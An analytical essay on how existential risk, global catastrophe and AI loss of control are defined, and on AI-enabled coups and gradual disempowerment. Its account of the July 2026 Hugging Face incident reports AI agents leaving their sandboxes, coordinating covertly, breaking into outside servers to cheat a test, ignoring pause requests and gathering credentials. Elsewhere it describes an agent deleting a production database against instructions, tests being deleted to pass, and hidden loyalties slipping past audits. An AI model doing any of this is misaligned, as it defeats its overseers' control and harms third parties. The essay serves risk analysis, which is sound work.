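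Some futures could be worse than no future. Some writers use the term s-risk for astronomical suffering, which is suffering on a far larger scale than any in history, perhaps among digital minds copied billions of times. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that some states may be much worse than death and suggests calling them "hellish", but doesn't explore them. His definition covers a permanent hell, since it would destroy the potential for desirable development, but puts it in the same category as an empty universe. Greaves's formula separates the two by how much value is lost. If the future would otherwise be worth 100 units and extinction is worth zero, extinction loses 100 units, while a future of torture worth minus 50 loses 150.

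Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on whether the loss is permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but humanity's prospects after 2200 would be as good as before. Bostrom's wording would exclude this case because no potential is permanently lost. Greaves is also willing to exclude it, on the grounds that nobody expects anything like it to happen. That would no longer be a good reason to narrow the definition if someone found a realistic way for it to happen.

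### Global catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide importance, and writers generally use the term for one from which civilisation can recover, to distinguish it from an existential catastrophe. The size thresholds vary widely. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, note that many definitions require a large loss of life, such as 10 per cent of all people, or about 800 million deaths today. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions "several million fatalities" or severe disruption to the global social and political order. COVID-19, with an official toll of about seven million, would pass the second threshold, but its toll is less than a hundredth of the first.

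Both works treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. This classification is correct if disruption alone can make an event a global catastrophe. But a test based on the number of deaths would exclude some existential risks, because a dictator could take permanent control of the world without killing 10 per cent of its people.

Bostrom's emphasis on permanence can make enormous disasters look minor. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that he sets the standard for an existential risk unnecessarily high. His 2002 scheme classifies genocide as a local disaster. Bostrom said that an endurable disaster can be extremely horrible, but he called the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. Anyone who adopts his priorities has a reason to spend little on preventing a war that would kill hundreds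 of millions, unless it might lead to a permanent catastrophe.

Ord justifies some spending on large disasters because they can make existential ones more likely, for instance by leaving governments too weak to deal with the next threat. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably tell the two kinds apart. Historians can't say whether a single global catastrophe could permanently change humanity's course, and economists struggle to forecast output even a year ahead. This uncertainty is a good reason not to ignore disasters that seem survivable, but the distinction is still meaningful because a civilisation either recovers or it doesn't, even if nobody can tell in advance.

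### Five cases

"Human extinction" is ambiguous too. In an article for Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres uses *terminal extinction* for the end of our species, whether or not it leaves successors, and *final extinction* for its end without successors. The table applies both meanings, the definitions by Bostrom and Ord, and the 10 per cent threshold to five outcomes.

| Outcome | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 | Global catastrophe (10% die) |
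|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans die and nothing replaces them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans die, but flourishing digital minds succeed them | Yes | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if something kills them |
| Humans live comfortably without any say | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Nine in ten people die and civilisation recovers | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| One permanent dictatorship rules the world | No | No | Yes, if it wastes most of the future's value | Yes, if life has little or no value | Only if it kills that many |

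In the fourth case, about 800 million people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. They couldn't know that civilisation would recover. Bostrom noted in 2002 that earlier generations may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach, though surviving technical knowledge would help. With the same illustrative numbers as before, and a value of 5 for a world that never recovers, the disaster would be existential under Greaves's formula only if the chance of recovery was below about 16 per cent. The answer in the table is "no" because the description of the case already includes the recovery.

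A permanent dictatorship could be an example of the third case if the ruler keeps everyone healthy, entertained and safe but gives them no say in how they are governed. Whether it is an existential catastrophe then depends on what the ruler does with the future and on how much self-government is worth.

### Humans die and digital minds succeed them

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason why our biological species should match what people have reason to value. He thinks permanently preventing people from turning into something else might itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves argues that humans are special because of their intelligence and capacity for well-being, so a takeover by a successor with both need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes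 Ord as saying that his definition isn't meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*.

A definition that counts only final extinction, in which humanity dies out without successors, leaves out what people who value humans in particular most want to protect. Parents who want their grandchildren to live won't be consoled if machines survive instead. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that Bostrom's definition allows humanity to be violently destroyed without any existential catastrophe. A company that promises to prevent "extinction" could therefore mean only final extinction and still welcome our species being replaced.

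In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The distinction explains part of the disagreement, because the table doesn't show how the humans die. If machines kill 8 billion people, that is a monstrous crime, however happy the machines are afterwards. If people gradually choose to have no children and hand over their affairs, the only question left is whether a world without humans is worse, so someone could accept this kind of extinction and still condemn the killing.

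The assumption that digital successors would flourish is also hard to check. Bostrom describes a future in which machines replace people but aren't conscious. It might be rich and technologically advanced, but no one would be there to enjoy it, and he counts it as a flawed realization. From outside, such a civilisation might look just like one full of happy minds. Greaves adds that even machines without feelings might create large numbers of beings that have them, which would change the verdict again. So even people who accept digital successors in principle have reason to oppose a takeover while they can't tell which kind of successor they would get.

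### Humans live comfortably without any say

Carlsmith was almost sure that permanently disempowering nearly everyone would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares only about the welfare of people now alive might disagree. If those people remain as healthy and happy as before, he or she may see little harm beyond any distress caused by the loss of control.

Bostrom estimates that the part of the universe people could reach has room for at least 10³⁴ years of human life. A billion people on Earth for a billion years would live only 10¹⁸ years. If humans stayed comfortably on Earth and nothing of value happened elsewhere, humanity would realise about one part in 10¹⁶ of that potential, which by this measure is almost as bad as extinction. If the machines in charge filled the rest of space with happy minds of their own, hardly any value would be lost. Both conclusions depend on adding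 up well-being across the universe, and neither gives any weight to whether people have a say.

Self-government can matter for two other reasons. Many people value it for its own sake and would refuse a comfortable life without it. It also lets people correct mistakes. Bostrom argues that because people may be badly wrong about what is valuable, they should preserve their ability to recognise it and steer the future accordingly. People without any say can no longer steer the future, and they stay comfortable only as long as whoever is in charge wants them to. The second reason seems stronger because it applies even to someone who cares only about comfort.

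### Who decides what humanity's potential is

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who first published their objection in 2021, argue that using the word "potential" builds a particular theory of value into the study of risk. They call this theory the techno-utopian approach and say it combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that people should explore ways of becoming more than human. Total utilitarianism is the view that more happy lives are better, whoever lives them. Strong longtermism is the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, likewise describe the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian.

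Cremer and Kemp's best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts this as permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would surely find that absurd. Cremer and Kemp also cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that an unpopular theory can still be true, but they worry that a small group with unusual values may decide which dangers everyone else should accept.

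Ord's definition seems more neutral than Bostrom's because it doesn't say what humanity's potential is. He proposes that people first make themselves safe from existential risks and then work out what future they want, during a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without first deciding what that potential is. Slowing technology, for example, protects people who fear new weapons but threatens the hopes of a transhumanist. They prefer Bostrom's wording in one respect, because readers can see his values and reject them.

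Bostrom concedes that flawed realization and subsequent ruination depend on value judgements. He compares the term "existential risk" to "democracy", which people can use even though they disagree about some cases. Nobody needs a complete moral theory to see that it would be a catastrophe if a few miserable survivors lived in a wrecked ecosystem while great technology lay unused. He adds that people with very different moral views have reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as wanting to continue a project that humanity shares or feeling a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them.

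These replies are convincing about extinction and about futures that almost everyone would hate, but they do little to support the claim that a peaceful society without space travel is a disaster. That claim depends on the enormous future populations in Bostrom's calculation and on the belief that failing to create them is a terrible loss. Cremer and Kemp are right that this belief doesn't follow from a general wish for humanity to survive.

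### Speaking only of extinction

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes and extinction might happen from the ethics of which futures are good. They suggest that some researchers could study only extinction. People can agree on whether any humans are alive without agreeing on what life is for, and "extinction" is harder to misunderstand than "existential catastrophe". They say journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

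Greaves replies that extinction is too narrow. It leaves out the permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent tyranny, which worry researchers at least as much. A government that cared only about the survival of the species would have no reason to object if AI made one person permanent ruler of the world. Researchers would still have to choose between terminal and final extinction, and so decide whether digital successors count as survival.

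For most purposes, it is clearest to name the feared outcome. Cremer and Kemp suggest listing dystopias that most theories of value would reject, as an easier first step than agreeing on humanity's potential. A list of extinction, permanent collapse, inescapable tyranny and mass torture would cover most of what Bostrom and Ord fear, and people could support it without wanting to colonise space. They would still disagree about whether to include a world in which AI looks after everyone but nobody can stop it.

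## Loss of human control

If AI looked after everyone but nobody could stop it, that would still be a loss of control. People also use the phrase for much smaller events. In 2025 an AI coding agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, which counts as a loss of control under some definitions.

### The wording of the definitions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed the literature for Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI systems, and found no agreed definition of loss of control. Their paper, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), quotes most of the definitions below.

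- The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*: one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".
- The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues: the systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible".
- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in its edition of July 2026: advanced AI systems operate outside human control, again with no clear path to regaining it.
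- The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- A 2025 report on emergency preparedness by RAND, an American research organisation: "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.
- A bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025: any one of seven kinds of behaviour. They include acting against instructions, going beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting a shutdown mechanism. The seventh is other unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity".

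None of these definitions requires AI to surpass people. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI", but the July 2026 edition omits "such as AGI". But some researchers set a higher standard. Stix and colleagues cite papers that expect a loss of control once AI is more intelligent than humans, and others that refer explicitly to superintelligence. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy proposal, describes a future system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

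The official definitions are probably right not to specify how capable a system must be. Whether people can control a system depends on their own skill and attention as well as on the system's ability. To escape control, it has to overcome whoever is trying to stop it, which is easier if the company running it is careless.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control partly by what people know, since there must be "no clear path" to regaining it. The 2026 edition instead uses their actual situation, in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Suppose a system has spread through a country's data centres, and engineers know that they can remove it by cutting the electricity for a month. The path is clear, but following it would do great damage, so the case meets the 2026 definition and arguably not the 2025 one. Now suppose people spend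 an hour unable to work out how to stop a system, until someone finds the right plug. There was no clear path during that hour, even though regaining control only required pulling the plug. The newer wording handles both cases better. The EU Code, RAND and the bill don't mention recovery at all, so an event that ends after five minutes can count as loss of control.

The definitions also differ on whose control matters. If a thief steals a model and directs it, someone still controls it, so neither edition's definition applies. The theft would probably count under the definition in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, because that definition concerns developers who can no longer reliably predict or steer their system.

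That review builds on four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. A system under explicit control follows orders literally, while one under implicit control interprets them with common sense. A system under intention-based control works out what the person wants, and one under delegated control does what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for orders. Literal obedience is sometimes impossible, since no system can obey the order "Disobey me", and it is often unsafe. For example, an agent told to make a program pass all its tests might delete the tests. Full delegation leaves people no way to direct the system. The review therefore counts only failures of implicit or intention-based control as loss of control, so a system can be out of control even when it does exactly what it was told.

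RAND's definition is about oversight, and most of the others are about control. Oversight means knowing what a system is doing and judging whether that is acceptable, while control means being able to change what it does. A bus passenger who sees the driver take a wrong turn has oversight but no control. A factory manager may be able to stop a production line without being able to see what it is doing.

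### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to settle what people mean by looking at the disasters they describe. They place each one on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. From these they derive three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can stop it easily and cheaply.
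- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is possible but difficult and perhaps very costly.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example.

They began with 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They kept the passages that explained in some detail how a bad outcome would happen and that fitted at least one of the four definitions in the EU Code, the bill, the 2025 edition of the Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four were a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

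The cost in dollars then became a score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

An event that costs one dollar scores 0, and one that costs 550 trillion dollars, the figure used for extinction, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the cost by equal amounts. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at 1.4 billion dollars, which scores 62, although an event at the top of the scale costs nearly 400,000 times as much.

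The 1.4 billion dollar threshold comes from a 2011 American government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least a billion dollars. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used 100 million dollars for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so their threshold would have been much lower if they had used that figure. They acknowledge that none of their boundaries is exact.

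The least costly of the twelve scenarios cost 30 billion dollars, so eight counted as bounded and the four extinctions as strict. In a typical bounded case, from a 2025 paper by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the system resists removal. People eventually take the affected computers offline and gradually recover.

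Because no scenario fell below the line, Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" doesn't refer to deviations, or to anything AI had done by 2025. The scenarios are weak evidence of what the term means, because people who write about the future of AI describe the disasters they think are worth warning about. They may also use the term for smaller failures that they leave out of their scenarios.

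The published scenarios seldom say how long the harm would last, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and in practice the scheme has one axis. A trading system that destroyed a fortune in a minute and then stopped would be severe but not persistent, while a junk mail program that nobody could remove from the internet would persist but do little damage. The dollar figures may not distinguish these cases, even though the definitions of the axes do.

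Money is also a poor measure of the outcomes people fear most. Dividing 550 trillion dollars among 8 billion people values each life at about 69,000 dollars. An AI system that nobody could stop, but that ran a growing economy, might cost nothing and so score as a minor deviation. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scheme because it is too uncertain for their method. They give no probabilities and don't say which capabilities would bring about each degree. The scheme is useful for sorting sudden disasters, but it does little to assess a world where people are comfortable and no longer in charge.

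### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face was not the test's target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". Most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and that had fewer safeguards than its products.

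The behaviour began in May, while OpenAI was training new models. The company had set up many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May one of them left a note for others on a shared internal system, and by the end of the month an agent had reached the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the system, which also deleted the messages. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

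The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some searched for answers on other companies' computers. They first took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of them already had the right answers by then but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found them, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

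Some agents noticed the problem in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and risky but still prioritized finding a solution. Another paused because its instructions didn't cover harming outside systems. A third agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and began stopping the test runs. The next day it linked the activity to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

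Much of this rests on OpenAI's account of its own failure. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a separate 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their analysis doesn't cover how the behaviour arose in May and June, or most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's networks.

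### Which definitions the incident meets

| Definition | Which AI | Can people regain control? | Control or oversight | Does the incident meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 | General-purpose | No clear path | Control | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | General-purpose | Only at extreme cost, or never | Control | No |
| *Singapore Consensus*, July 2026 | "Advanced" | No clear path | Control | No |
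| Gladstone Action Plan | Able to escape all containment | No | Control | No |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose | Not mentioned | Control | Yes, read literally |
| RAND | Autonomous and general-purpose | Not mentioned | Oversight | Arguably |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any | Not mentioned | Both | Almost certainly |
| October 2026 review | General-purpose agents | Not mentioned | Control by the developer | Yes |

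The bill's definition is the easiest to meet. The agents went beyond the intended scope, which is enough on its own, as breaking the operators' rules would be. A lawyer might argue that the word "otherwise" before the seventh item makes harm to humanity a condition of all seven, but the other six make sense without that condition.

The EU Code joins its three abilities with "or", so losing any one of them counts as loss of control. The incident fits this wording because OpenAI could not reliably direct the model, though it could still shut it down. Stix and colleagues, who wrote before the incident, argue against reading the Code so literally, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant effect on the European market. On that reading, the incident probably falls short. It also falls short on their own scale unless the total cost exceeded 1.4 billion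 dollars.

Oversight certainly failed, so RAND's definition applies if the failure was "potentially catastrophic". Obtaining the data was not catastrophic, but agents with the same access and a more harmful aim could have done far worse. Whether that is enough depends on whether "potentially" refers to what these agents might have done next or to what other agents might do in their place.

The Safety Report's definitions are harder to apply than the table suggests. Nobody was directing the agents between 8 and 19 July, so they were arguably operating outside anyone's control. But OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and began using it as soon as it understood what was happening. The response was expensive because OpenAI also quarantined the model and delayed the training of others, but "extremely costly" must mean more than that if the phrase is to cover disasters. For those eleven days,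 OpenAI was like the factory manager who has a stop button but can't see the production line. A definition based only on whether the button works will miss this kind of failure.

None of the definitions requires malice. An earlier Fortune article (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as mapping out what it could do, with some caution. His account is reassuring about the agent's aims, but those aims made little difference to whether anyone was in control.

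### What current systems can do

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for a loss of control, but not at levels that would enable one. One reason was that agents failed on long tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Another was that when models undermined oversight, they usually failed in basic ways or somebody noticed. They also judged that a loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities over a long period outside the laboratory, which the systems of the time couldn't do.

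After July, their conclusion still held by their own definition, but several of the reasons for it did not. The agents kept going for days, divided the work among themselves, restored their access after a repair and went unnoticed for longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. Individual agents may still have been unreliable, and OpenAI reports that they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. But they could pick up where others had left off, so the group's work could continue when one agent failed.

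Bengio and colleagues were also reassured by the difficulty of self-replication. A model needs computers to run copies of itself, and in tests models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require. The agents in July got onto other companies' servers without being customers, which makes identity checks less of a barrier, though running a large model on a server takes much more than access to it. OpenAI could stop the model behind the agents because it was running at OpenAI.

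The *Singapore Consensus* came out in July but is based on a May conference, held before the incident was public. Its contributors also considered current capabilities insufficient. They were more worried about people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, and cited two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as signs of how far this had gone. Some existing agents can earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. The contributors report credible fears among scientists that such agents could soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Anyone who released such an agent and stopped supervising it would have given up control voluntarily.

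The October review reaches more cautious conclusions, partly because it covers older systems. It includes 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three of its authors independently rated how reliable each study's results were, including whether the study covered the whole of the ability in question, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They then judged each of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, based on the balance of evidence across the studies that had tested it.

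Six properties received the label "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task), self-preservation, persuasion, agency and goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training). Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two studies of self-replication had conflicting results, so it was labelled "speculative". Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was labelled "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring makes it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and aren't probabilities.

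None of the 19 studies got a high rating for whether its results would hold in real use. The paper suggests this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape would have to give it a chance to escape. The July incident is the kind of evidence the studies lack, because nobody designed it to produce a striking result and the servers belonged to real companies. It strongly supports the findings on reward hacking, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

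The incident provides less evidence about the review's main concern, a system that seeks power and resists correction. OpenAI does report that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence, in which agents with different goals all acquire resources. But the agents were still working around a test that rewarded break-ins, under reduced safeguards, and it isn't clear that they would do the same on an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

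### False alarms and missed warnings

Stix and colleagues worry that a broad definition leads to "crying wolf". Under the bill's wording, a chatbot that answers in French after its user has asked for English has acted against its instructions. If every such error counts as a loss of control, such losses happen constantly and do almost no harm. Officials may then learn to ignore the term and dismiss even the severe cases as speculation. Stix and colleagues would therefore reserve the term for bounded and strict cases.

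A narrow definition has the opposite fault. If it requires that there be no path to regaining control, it may be met only when a warning is no longer useful, because people often find out whether such a path exists only by trying to regain control. Stix and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost. They also accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse, but they set deviations aside for the rest of their work.

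Safety engineers can keep the broad meaning without treating every case as a disaster. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that other safety-critical industries have used for decades. The method starts from a system's safety constraints, the limits within which it must operate. Control is lost when the system goes outside those limits, even if every component is working as designed. On this view, a loss of control is usually a hazard, distinct from any harm that may follow. Similarly, in aviation, an aeroplane that departs from its intended flight path is out of control even if the pilot recovers it a few seconds later.

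Barrett and colleagues and the Safety Report differ partly on where loss of control belongs in a definition of AI risk. Barrett and colleagues usually treat it as a step towards harm, though they also mention the view that losing control of an AI is a harm in itself, whatever happens next. The Safety Report's wording makes it nearly an outcome. Treating it as a step seems better for prevention, because people can still act before the harm occurs. However, this requires someone to write down the limits in advance, which is much easier for an aeroplane than for an agent that can attempt almost anything on a computer.

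Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the months before July, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance. A rule that staff must report any agent that communicates or connects where it shouldn't, however little damage it does, might have gotten the warning to them, though a different definition of loss of control would not have done so by itself.

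Such a rule can't rank incidents by the damage they cause. The agent that wiped the production database did more immediate damage than the one that left a note on 12 May. The note did OpenAI no harm and would have scored close to zero on Apollo's scale, but it was the more important warning because it was an early sign that agents could work together in ways nobody had authorised.

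## Concentrated power and the gradual loss of human influence

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something nobody had asked for, but AI systems could also do great harm by following orders. A president with enough obedient AI systems might be able to govern without anyone's consent. If businesses and governments replaced people with AI one job at a time, people could lose their influence over both without anyone planning it.

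### Coups with few accomplices

Seizing power normally takes many people. Soldiers have to occupy the streets, officials have to carry out orders, and most of the public has to put up with the new rulers. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI more capable than people could remove an obstacle to coups, even in established democracies, namely that soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders. A head of government could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him or her, which would carry out those orders.

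The loyalty could also be hidden. The head of an AI company might build military robots that pass every security test but secretly serve him, then wait for the army to deploy them. He wouldn't need any officers to support him. If AI systems were designing their own successors by then, they could pass the loyalty on.

A small group could also keep the best AI systems for itself. Davidson and colleagues consider systems with superhuman skill at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Officials or executives with exclusive access to such systems could gain power step by step until they could stage a successful coup. An intelligence explosion would make this easier by widening a small lead.

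Davidson and colleagues want governments to set rules for their own use of advanced AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. They want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties and to share the most capable ones with several parties. Sharing looks more dependable than auditing, since a capable system may recognise the audit and behave well until it ends. The argument that AI could concentrate power is weakest if the courts, the legislature and rival companies have AI about as good as the ruler's, because they could use it to oppose him. Replacing an army with robots would also take years, giving others time to object. The danger is greatest where one group has a long lead in AI or supplies it to the whole state.

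Making AI obedient doesn't solve this problem, because the machines would then obey a handful of people. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a post of 8 September 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He doubts that companies can control superintelligence, but adds that if they did, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

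That follows only if the machines obey every order. A developer could train them to refuse unlawful ones, but a machine that may refuse its owner is harder to control, which is what people who fear a loss of control want to avoid. One compromise is a system that may decline to act but never resists being switched off. Without some such limit, a would-be dictator who replaces his soldiers with machines also endangers himself. The soldiers might have stopped him, but they might also have stopped the machines, which could easily take power from him if they turned out to be disloyal.

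Leaders of AI companies acknowledge the problem. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI and, separately, that one person or company could use a very powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. In an interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, and suggested some form of joint oversight by democratic governments.

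### Crime, oppression and the meaning of "AI risk"

Criminals who misuse AI usually want to get money or hurt people, and they leave the courts and the police in place. A gang that imitates a relative's voice to steal savings needs a system that does one thing well, and the police can still pursue the gang. Governments can also misuse technology without seizing any new office. As examples of surveillance by democracies, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and Poland's use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. A coup differs from both kinds of misuse because it removes the institutions that could punish the people responsible.

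There is a reasonable case for excluding all such harms from the definition of AI risk. The AI does what its user intends, so the user is at fault, and the law already forbids fraud and treason. Calling a coup an AI risk may also lead people to focus on testing AI systems when the problem is a weak parliament.

On the other hand, the user may be unable to do the harm without the AI system, and the developer can often prevent it more easily than the police can, by training the system to refuse. A permanent dictatorship would be little better for the people living under it if the software had worked as designed. If the goal is to reduce the total harm from AI, these arguments seem stronger.

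The narrow use of "AI risk" also requires that the harm depend on AI becoming more capable than people. It covers an AI-enabled coup, in which machines have to do the work of thousands of soldiers and officials, but not the fraud with the imitated voice. Biological weapons are a borderline case, because a system that knows no more than an expert could still give an amateur knowledge they would never have acquired alone.

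### Why institutions serve people

Rulers may also stop needing their people's cooperation without any coup. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Ball (2026) argues that political power has always depended on labour, because governments needed soldiers and police officers to enforce their decisions and taxpayers to fund them. If machines can do the enforcing and data centres can supply the revenue, a government no longer has to give ordinary people a say in return for their work and taxes. Ball, who speaks for himself and not for OpenAI, considers concentrated power the largest long-run risk from AI.

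*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this idea in the most detail. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but the paper gives more weight to the fact that none of these systems can run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

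In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. So the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. People can buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because their work is useful to somebody else.

Suppose AI can do most of that work better or more cheaply. A firm that keeps its staff then loses customers to one that replaces them with AI. That firm can copy a trained system in minutes, while a person takes years to train, and it avoids the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with employees. Young people have less reason to learn a skill that AI may soon take over, and as fewer of them learn it, firms depend more on AI. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, or to AI systems that manage money themselves, and businesses gradually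 stop making what people want because people have less to spend.

States need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because modern economies and mass armies depended on educated and willing citizens. They point to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxes, as evidence that governments are less attentive to citizens whose money they don't need. Even a dictator relies on secret police who could refuse an order. A government that used AI to earn its revenue, run its offices and guard its streets would lose all these reasons to keep people content.

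Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have so far spread from person to person, which limits how harmful they can be, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit doesn't apply to an ideology that AI systems can invent, refine and pass to one another. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and even models from other companies can now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage and became famous only because human users shared it, so it is weak evidence that culture could function without people.

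No AI system has to disobey anyone in this account. AI must outcompete people in almost every role, but in each role it only has to be better value than the person who would otherwise do the job. That is much easier than outperforming the best expert.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of what society does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper compares people in this situation with cattle on an industrial farm, which don't understand or influence the system that feeds them. The comparison may be too optimistic, because farmers feed cattle in order to sell them, and people who did no useful work would lack that protection.

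### Wages and taxes in figures

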